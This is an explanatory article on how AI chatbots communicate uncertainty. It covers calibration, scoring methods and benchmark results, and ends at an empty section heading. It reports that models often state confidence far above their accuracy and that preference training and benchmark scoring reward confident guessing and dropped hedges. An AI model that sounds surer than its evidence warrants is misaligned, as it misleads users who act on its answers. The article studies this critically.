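# Communicating uncertainty in AI outputs so that users do not treat them as settled

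## What is the difference between confidence and certainty?

Communicating uncertainty in AI outputs means telling users how likely an answer is to be right and how well supported it is. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. These models get some facts wrong, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that users may act on an error when nothing in the answer signals doubt.

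Suppose a tenant asks an AI system how long she has to appeal against a tribunal's decision. It could answer "You have 28 days" or "You have 28 days; I put that at 80%". If she treats the first answer as settled, she can write the date in her diary and stop looking. The second answer lets her start drafting to that timetable, but she would need to look up the rule before deciding to wait until day 27. If missing the deadline would cost her £5,000, a one-in-five chance that the answer is wrong means an expected loss of up to £1,000. The loss could be lower because the true deadline might be later than 28 days, but it would still be worth spending ten minutes checking the tribunal's rules. If she treats the first answer as settled, she puts her expected loss at zero and has no reason to check.

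A flat answer states no probability, so the reader supplies one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that human experts' knowledge has little practical value unless the people who receive it know how sound it is, and that it can do harm if it breeds unwarranted confidence. A number is one way to convey how sound a claim is. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", marks a claim as doubtful without saying how doubtful. A caveat states a specific limit on a finding and should accompany it, for example "this applies only to decisions made after the rules changed".

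### One word, several quantities

Five terms need keeping apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the tenant's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | The state in which no doubt remains, so that people treat a claim as settled; a probability of 100% | She stops looking |
| Likelihood | How probable it is that a statement is true or an event will occur | An 80% chance that the limit is 28 days |
| Analytic confidence | How sound and stable the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood judgement are | Higher if the 80% rests on the tribunal's own rules, lower if it rests on an old forum post |
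| Model confidence | The probability a model assigns, or says it assigns, to its answer being right | The system's 80% |
| Felt confidence | How sure a person is of an answer, whether their own or the AI system's | How sure she is after reading it |

People use the word "confidence" for any of the last three. A model may assign 90% to an answer, and the software may print "high confidence" beside it. Without anyone lying, a colleague may then take the label to mean that the sources are solid, although the 90% didn't describe the sources. A manager who hears about the answer third-hand may simply feel sure of it.

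Even "model confidence" can refer to more than one measurement. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes what a model writes when asked how sure it is ("I'm 70% sure") from what researchers can infer from its internal probabilities, such as the probability it gives each option on a multiple-choice question. The two may differ. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) lists several meanings that political scientists give to "confidence": a trait of persons, a property of data (as in "confidence interval"), or a synonym for likelihood.

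Of these, felt confidence tells us the least about the world. *Certainty in Categorical Judgment of Size* reports no straightforward relationship between how sure people are and how accurate they are. Philosophers make a similar distinction between psychological certainty, which is being supremely convinced, and epistemic certainty, which a belief has when the reasons for it give it the highest possible standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) notes that people can be unable to doubt something false. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it.

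Certainty differs from even very high confidence because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower it. Suppose a claim is held at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and evidence arrives that is a thousand times more probable if the claim is false. The odds fall to 99 to 1,000, and confidence in the claim drops to about 9%. A claim held at 100% would stay at 100%. Some philosophers disagree, including Timothy Williamson, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that a belief can have probability 1 today and lose it when later evidence destroys the knowledge behind it. That dispute is about how to model knowledge, and it gives no reason to put an AI system's answer at 100%.

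### What 90% allows

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Steyvers and Peters illustrate it with a person or model that reports 75% confidence over many questions: calibration is best when 75% of those answers are right. (The formulas that turn this into a score come with the measurements themselves.)

A calibrated system that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers will be wrong on about 10 of them. These errors are expected at 90% confidence and don't mean the system has malfunctioned. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten such answers are all correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so someone who asks ten questions a day will get at least one wrong answer on most days.

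An old objection to putting a probability on a single claim is that it has none, because the time limit either is 28 days or isn't. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, presses a version of this against intelligence analysts, using the example of a man deciding whether to go to a party. Levin argues that an analyst who calls the man's attendance "unlikely" is really reporting how sure the analyst is that he will stay at home. Levin would call that quantity "analytic certainty", run it from 50% to 99%, and keep "confidence" for the rigour of the process that produced the judgement. Levin seems right about what the number describes. The 80% in the tenant's answer describes the state of somebody's knowledge, because the tribunal's rule isn't random. Levin's vocabulary is less helpful, since a "certainty" of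 60% leaves a great deal of doubt, and the proposal mainly shows that practitioners haven't agreed on the words. Calibration also answers most of the objection, because anybody with the records can check an 80% against all the answers given at 80%, though not against a single answer.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence signal useful. A system that attaches "90%" to every answer and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help the user find the wrong answers. The system lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common way to measure discrimination is to draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and check how often the right one has the higher confidence. With a useless signal, this happens half the time. A system can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it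 gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, a user who learns the pattern could catch every error, but a user who takes 95% literally will be badly misled.

### Two kinds of 50%

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a town council on another continent might also say 50% when asked whether it will replace its mayor this year, but only the coin estimate is based on firm knowledge.

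The difference between confidence and certainty shows when new evidence arrives. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads is still 50% after ten heads in a row. Now suppose the coin's bias is unknown, and every bias from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start. The chance of heads on the first toss is also 50%, but it rises to two in three after one head and eleven in twelve after ten. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe this in terms of second-order uncertainty, the weight a person gives to each possible value of the "right" probability. Before any tosses, all the weight is on 50% for the fair coin, while for the unknown coin it is spread over the whole range and averages 50%. One might doubt that a single number even suits the second kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks what anyone's degree of belief should be that the world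 will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, and why it should be 0.75 and not 0.75001.

Analytic confidence describes how well founded a judgement of likelihood is. The UK government's guidance for its intelligence analysts has them report it separately from likelihood, and the two can vary independently. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that the chances of drawing a black card (one in two), a diamond (one in four) or an ace (one in thirteen) from a shuffled deck differ a lot but rest on equally good reasoning. They split analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the right probability, and how much further study would be likely to change the judgement.

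Analysts can think a judgement very likely to be true but still have low confidence in it. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the head of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. By Hayden's later account, analysts were virtually sure that the site had a military purpose. But they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, so he told the president that he could offer the judgement only "with low confidence". Bush decided against a strike.

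Weak evidence was probably not the only reason for the decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material and that more information was still coming in, so waiting carried little risk. They contrast it with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which President Obama approved although his advisers disagreed about the odds. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. By then Obama's officials had run out of feasible ways to learn more. For a decision-maker acting on an analyst's report, the third part of confidence often matters most, because it bears on whether to act now or look further.

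The difference between a well-founded 50% and an ignorant 50% matters to the tenant because the tenant can check before deciding, and the value of checking depends on whether there is anything to find out. If the only choice were whether to take a single bet at fixed odds, the two would have the same expected value, and most decision theorists reasonably regard a preference for the first as a mistake in that case.

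### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can come from randomness in the thing itself or from not knowing something that someone could know. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that the first kind is called "aleatoric", from the Latin *alea* for the rolling of dice, and the second "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge. The textbook rule is that more evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In the example from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), no amount of extra training data would let a language model predict the tosses of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy.

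A language model's uncertainty can come from chance or from ignorance, so low confidence doesn't always mean that the model lacks a fact. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes uncertainty to chance when a question is ambiguous or has several equally valid answers. For example, a model asked to recommend a novel may spread its probability over dozens of titles without being ignorant of anything. A model trained mostly on English is uncertain from ignorance when asked something in a language with little written material, and more text in that language would help.

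Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what the model of the situation includes. Someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than by guessing, and what had looked like chance would turn out to be ignorance. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) repeats a standard example from machine learning, in which two classes of object overlap when the system measures one feature but may be separable when it measures a second. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the split between chance and ignorance too crude for language models, though perhaps a useful foundation.

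A more serious problem affects the rule that evidence reduces ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it fails as usually stated, with a construction simple enough to follow in full:

- A hidden fair coin has already landed, and nobody has seen it.
- There are two places to collect data. Every observation at the first place is a fresh coin flip, unrelated to the hidden coin. An observation at the second place shows the hidden coin.
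- All the training data come from the first place, and the question is what an observation at the second place will show.

A million more observations from the first place leave the answer at 50%, but one observation from the second settles it. The uncertainty is plainly ignorance, since anyone who had seen the coin would have none, yet more of the same data doesn't reduce it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty itself and the kind of evidence available.

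The construction is artificial, but ordinary cases come close. If the tribunal changed its time limit last month, training a model on another million older documents would bring it no closer to the right answer, while checking the current rules once would be enough. Young also shows that a common measure of ignorance, disagreement among separately trained networks, can fall to zero while the ignorance remains. Several systems trained on the same outdated documents could all give 28 days as the limit.

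### Reliance that follows accuracy

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as for people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is different from increasing or decreasing their trust. In the review's example, users who follow a more accurate system on everything get better results, but they are only complying with it.

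If a system gives 100 answers and 90 are right, a user who accepts them all makes 10 errors of overreliance. A user who rejects half at random accepts only 5 wrong answers but loses 45 right ones. If the system flags 12 answers as doubtful, and 8 of the 10 wrong answers are among them, a user who rejects only the flagged answers accepts 2 wrong ones and loses 4 right ones. If she checks the flagged answers instead of rejecting them, she keeps those 4 and loses only some time. The improvement comes entirely from the signal's discrimination, meaning how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and from the user's willingness to act on it.

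Many common measures of reliance can't detect this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two: how often people switch from their first answer to the system's, and how far they shift a numerical estimate towards it. Both measure how much people rely on the advice, but without a separate record of when the advice was right, they don't show whether people should have relied on it.

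Underreliance can be a larger error than overreliance. In the study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice (underreliance), and bad advice misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right (overreliance). Both rates are low, and they are only roughly comparable because they have different bases. They rose sharply when the teams saw agreement. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one AI system backed a team's own wrong answer, and overreliance passed 10% when the AI systems agreed with each other on a wrong answer.

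## Does an AI model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

Researchers who tested models in 2025 and 2026 mostly found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy. Some of the gaps were very large among answers given with 90% confidence or more, although the best models' confidence came close to their accuracy on some tests. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers obtained the confidence figure, how they scored it and how hard their questions were.

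### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a model answers the tenant with "28 days", and gave "28" a probability of 0.8 and "days" 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.79. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that every model of this kind produces this probability because of how it generates text, whereas someone has to elicit or interpret the other signals.

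Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which isn't the same as the probability of the claim. If the model puts 0.5 on "28 days" and 0.3 on "four weeks", the claim has a combined probability of 0.8, but neither phrasing gets more than 0.5. Longer answers also tend to score lower, since ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60. Researchers often correct for length by taking a root (here the tenth root, which gives back 0.95), but the result is no longer the probability of the wording or the claim. The method works best on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the token probabilities.

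Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 16 of 20 answers are "28 days", the confidence is 80%. Someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing, so that "four weeks" counts as "28 days". This method catches many made-up answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. But agreement only measures how stable an answer is, and a model trained on outdated rules could give the same wrong number all 20 times.

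The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. Most recent tests do this because it works with any system and needs only one answer. The reply can be a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure", which testers must convert to a number before scoring it. Either way, the model generates the reply like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the count over 20 samples. The reply also changes with the wording of the request. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that the numbers they collected may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

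A model's token probabilities can match how often it is right even when the confidence it states does not, and the reverse can also happen. A person reading a chatbot's reply sees only the text.

### Scoring the number

To score any of these signals, a researcher needs two things for each answer: the confidence and whether the answer was right. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

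ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 24 of those are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
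| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The average calibration error is 0.09, but the error varies with stated confidence. The model is right 60% of the time when it states 60% confidence, but much less than 90% of the time when it states 90%. The result also depends on how the researcher divides the answers into confidence bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out in a wide bin.

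The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. In the example, the squared differences add up to 12.6 for the 60 confident answers and 9.6 for the other 40, which gives a Brier score of 0.222.

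Because the Brier score squares each error, it is lowest on average when stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If answers of a certain kind are right 75% of the time, labelling them 90% gives an average score of 0.21, while labelling them 75% gives 0.1875. Relabelling the 60 confident answers this way would lower the example's Brier score from 0.222 to 0.2085, so only 0.0135 of the original score came from miscalibration. The rest came from the model often being wrong and its stated confidence not separating the right answers from the wrong ones. A ranking of models by Brier score therefore doesn't measure calibration alone.

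After the relabelling, the calibration error is zero, but confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence 34% of the time and lower confidence 17% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Counting ties as half gives a score, called AUROC, of 0.58, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected from chance. A user who checked only the 40 less confident answers would find 16 of the 31 errors.

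Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. That seems wrong for someone who has time to check ten answers out of a hundred, since the order is enough to choose which ten. She needs the score itself when she has to decide whether an answer is good enough to act on.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

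*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), an early study, found that the token probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering.

Two papers from 2022 reported more encouraging results. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True), the probability a model gives that one of its own sampled answers is correct, and P(IK), short for "I know", an estimate of whether the model can answer a question at all, usually made by a small classifier added to the model. Larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to elementary maths problems. The stated figures were reasonably calibrated, even on types of question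 that were not in the training set, and did not simply reproduce GPT-3's token probabilities. So a model can state its confidence fairly well, at least when trained to.

Calibration was worse without such training. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues used a range of prompts to ask models how sure they were. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the stated confidence was often too high, but calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

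That improvement has been uneven. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), models answered forecasting questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Their average confidence was 74–82%, but they were right only 65–69% of the time. Even on the forecasts they got wrong, their confidence averaged 69–80%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models under two conditions, one of which buried the evidence they needed. The table shows the results for answers given with the highest confidence.

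| Test | Model | Answers at 90% or more | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| Same | GPT-5.2 (XHigh setting) | 104 | 95.9% | 33.7% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, clean evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Same, buried evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

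The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on 20 forecasts. Sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but even 86% is below the model's stated confidence.

GPT-5.2's figure of 34% is strange because Kalshi's contracts settle as yes or no, so tossing a coin would do better. The figure is also about half the overall accuracy of the models in the test, so GPT-5.2 must have done much better on the forecasts it was less sure of. The low figure could reflect a real failure on lopsided questions, but it could also come from how the study matched confidence to outcomes, so the exact number may not be reliable.

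In the buried condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence below 90% for only 5 of its 123 answers, and 4 of those 5 were wrong. But it stated 90% or more for its other 22 errors, so a user who checked only the answers below 90% would have missed them. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more in the same test.

The same models were better calibrated on other tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and judged only these three respectable. These averages again hide large errors at some confidence levels. GPT-5.2 was off by just 0.008 at its highest confidence level but by 0.5 in its worst bin, and Gemini 3.1 was off by 0.75 in its worst bin. The slightly older Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task but had a calibration error of 0.27.

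GPT-5.2 is nearly perfectly calibrated at the top of the confidence scale on proofs, but it is off by 62 points on forecasts. Part of the reason must be that calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. A model that puts 98% on everything will look well calibrated on an easy test and terrible on a hard one. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, is the extreme case. At a time when no model scored above 30% on it, most had calibration errors above 70%. A user would need to know how well calibrated the model is on questions like hers, and she can't learn that from a single published figure.

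*ConfidenceBench*, the broadest recent comparison, uses 200 private multiple-choice questions that ffrench-Constant wrote by hand to be difficult in different ways. Some need spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others ask for details a model has no way to look up, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right. Someone who guessed at random and put 25% on each guess would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

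Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, where lower is better, and five of the fifteen models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. Larger models scored better than smaller ones in every family. More reasoning mostly helped too. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so not all of these models are overconfident.

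ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model (Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 82.7%) was not the best calibrated. This is thin, given that it tied with the winner to three decimal places and that a Brier score partly measures accuracy anyway. Their human baseline, at 0.105, was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The wide spread between models is the more solid finding.

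Buyers can't easily find out how well their own system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, though all nine reported dozens of results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). OpenAI had reported calibration for GPT-4 in 2023.

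### Does the wording match the model's own doubt?

Most people never ask a model for a numerical confidence level, so they see only how sure its wording sounds. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a test of whether that wording is faithful, meaning that how decisively an answer states each claim matches the model's internal confidence in it. Too much hedging counts against the model just as too little does.

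Suppose a model answers that the tenant has 28 days in half of its samples and 14 days in the other half. "You have 28 days" would be unfaithful, while "I'm not sure, but I think it's 28 days" would be about right. If all of the samples give 28 days, only the unhedged sentence is faithful.

An answer can be wrong even when its wording faithfully reflects the model's confidence. If the tribunal has changed its rule and every sample repeats the old limit, the model is confident in the wrong limit, and an unhedged answer reports that confidence faithfully. Users therefore need calibration as well as faithfulness. *MetaFaith* (2025), which extends this line of work, measures the two separately. It assesses the wording with a rank correlation between internal confidence and decisiveness, and uses calibration error and the Brier score to compare confidence with accuracy.

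Yona and colleagues tested various models on factual questions and found them poor at conveying their uncertainty. The models dated from early 2024, and the exact scores have surely changed since. The concern still applies, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's near-constant stated confidence of 98% is what one would expect if a model's stated confidence didn't track its internal uncertainty. The internal signal may also be equally flat, and distinguishing between these explanations would require token probabilities or repeated samples. Finding out whether readers interpret hedges as developers intend would require studying people.

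### Why training rewards sounding sure

Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration. The model predicts each next token in a vast amount of text, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave the token that came next. Suppose it makes a batch of yes-or-no predictions at 90% confidence and 75% of them are correct. Its average penalty is 0.65, but it would have been 0.56 if the model had given them 75%. A simple adjustment to a miscalibrated model's probabilities would therefore lower its penalty, and training tends to make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

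That later stage often uses human preferences. People compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A rater who doesn't know the tribunal's rule might see "The limit is 28 days" beside "I think the limit is 28 days, but check the current rules". Both answers give the same limit, so if the rater picks the first because it sounds more helpful, the comparison only teaches the model to drop the hedge. Over many such comparisons, the model will learn to drop hedges whether or not it has grounds for doubt.

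*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that this kind of training rewards confident responses regardless of correctness. The GPT-4 plots are consistent with that, but they can't separate the effect of a dislike of hedges from the effects of everything else that reinforcement learning changed. The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which chat-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it.

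Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that could be right, even a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday, therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose versions that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

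OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) has a striking pair of results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first. If it also subtracted a point for every wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the other model −4.

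The proposed alternative is to put a price on errors and to state it in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 75% a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, which is a slip, and the later journal version has 3.) The expected score for answering is then:

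- at 80% confidence, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so answering pays;
- at 70% confidence, 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so "I don't know" is better.

The break-even point is 75% confidence. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points, and at a threshold of zero, errors carry no penalty, as in an ordinary exam.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this cut Gemini's errors from about 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, which counts against the safeguard under ordinary grading. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for errors, which would give developers who want higher scores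 a reason to adopt it.

The same experiment is a good test of the confidence a model acts on, because it looks at when the model answers instead of the number it writes. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

### Objections to the exam argument

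Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this diagnosis. In their view, a language model only continues text plausibly, filling gaps in its training data with whatever fits. They argue that it has no representation of what it knows, so it can't choose to withhold an answer, and no scoring rule will change that. They propose an external checker that tests each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail, and they report that their own version prevented all false answers in their experiments.

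The SimpleQA figures are evidence against the claim that models can't withhold answers. The GPT-5 model declined about half of the questions and made roughly a third as many errors as o4-mini, while getting almost as many right. Abstaining at random would have reduced right answers and errors in the same proportion. Even if such abstention is just another learned pattern of text, as Ackermann and Emanuilov reply, it is what users want, because it occurs mostly when the answer would have been wrong. Their case for checking is stronger, because no change to the scoring would make a model abstain on an outdated fact that it has learned thoroughly. But the checker can only confirm what is in its store.

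Others argue that some errors are unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues grant part of this and in fact prove a related result about models fresh from pretraining:

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging validity) − V/E − δ

The misjudging rate is how often the model's own probabilities would fail to separate valid statements from errors in an equal mix of the two. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a weak measure of how miscalibrated the model's probabilities over text are. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. A model that can't tell the right date from the others must then either make many errors or have a large δ. In an idealised setting, if 20% of the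 birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

So pretraining produces errors even from perfect data, and incentives aren't the origin of the problem. The argument about exams is meant to explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. It would also be nearly useless, so the practical question seems to be how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one.

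The scoring argument proves that guessing scores better than abstaining on these benchmarks, but not that benchmark scores are the main reason models guess. The experiment didn't train any model under the new rules. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions while leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so a developer who wants to resist the incentive evidently can. A more convincing test would train two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, and compare how they answer ordinary questions.

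Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the fix: real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful hedges such as "I would guess 28 days". A model could learn to follow a 75% confidence rule in an exam and still answer the tenant too readily, because she doesn't mention in her question that a mistake would cost her £5,000.

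## Why do people treat AI answers as settled?

When the tenant reads "You have 28 days", she has to guess how sure the system is. A housing officer who doubts the rule will usually say so, hesitate or check the handbook, so if he answers at once without a hedge, she can reasonably assume that he knows. In HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, the psychologist Clara Colombatto lists tone of voice, facial expression and posture among the cues that people use to show confidence, and notes that AI systems often lack them. If training has taught a model to drop its hedges whether or not it has grounds for doubt, the tenant learns very little from the absence of a hedge, but she may still assume that the system knows, as she would with the housing officer.

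### What observers read into a bare answer

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested how people judge an agent's confidence when they see only its choice. In the first of seven experiments, participants picked which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another agent do the same task and guessed, from 0 to 100, how confident it was in each choice. The researchers told participants that the agent was either another person or a robot, but generated the choices and response times of both with the same formulas, based on a real person's performance.

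Observers judged both a robot and a person to be more confident when they answered quickly, when the pattern was easy to see and when they chose correctly. These cues are sensible, because people tend to be surer of quick, easy and correct decisions. But observers also judged the robot to be more confident than the person when both behaved the same way. This gap appeared in other versions of the experiment, with one exception.

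| Task | Label on the AI agent | Confidence attributed to AI | Confidence attributed to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the pattern, human-like timing | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern, fast and regular timing | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Same, with no picture of either agent | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
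| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

None of these agents talked, although HotHardware blamed "smooth-talking AI" in its headline. When the researchers removed the pictures, the two agents differed only in their labels, so neither good prose nor a missing facial expression can explain the gap.

The last experiment found at least part of the cause. Participants watched two algorithms make choices and learned after each one whether it was right. One algorithm averaged 79% and the other 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate and stopped giving feedback. Participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had done better earlier (58.9 versus 55.1), so they seem to have inferred confidence from ability. This difference is less than half the gap between robot and person in the first experiment. A few minutes of watching may have less effect than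 a lifetime of beliefs about computers, or something else may add to the gap.

The exception in the table fits this explanation, since people may not expect a computer to read faces better than a person does. *A race to belief* (2025) reports a similar split among 102 Colombian university students, who favoured AI in hypothetical scenarios about facts but favoured other people in scenarios about social matters.

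The tenant could think that an adviser sounds sure without being confident in the advice himself. Ratings in the fifties and sixties are also well short of certainty, and the gap between robot and person narrowed as participants watched more choices. But the label affected behaviour too. In the experiment on advice, participants made their own choice, saw another agent's and could then switch. They switched in about 30% of the cases where the two disagreed, and more often when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

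People may also doubt themselves more when they think an answer comes from a machine. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots and then saw a partner's answer. When they thought the partner was a computer, they were less confident in their own answers and changed them more often. Only 14 adults took part, so this is weak evidence.

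### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

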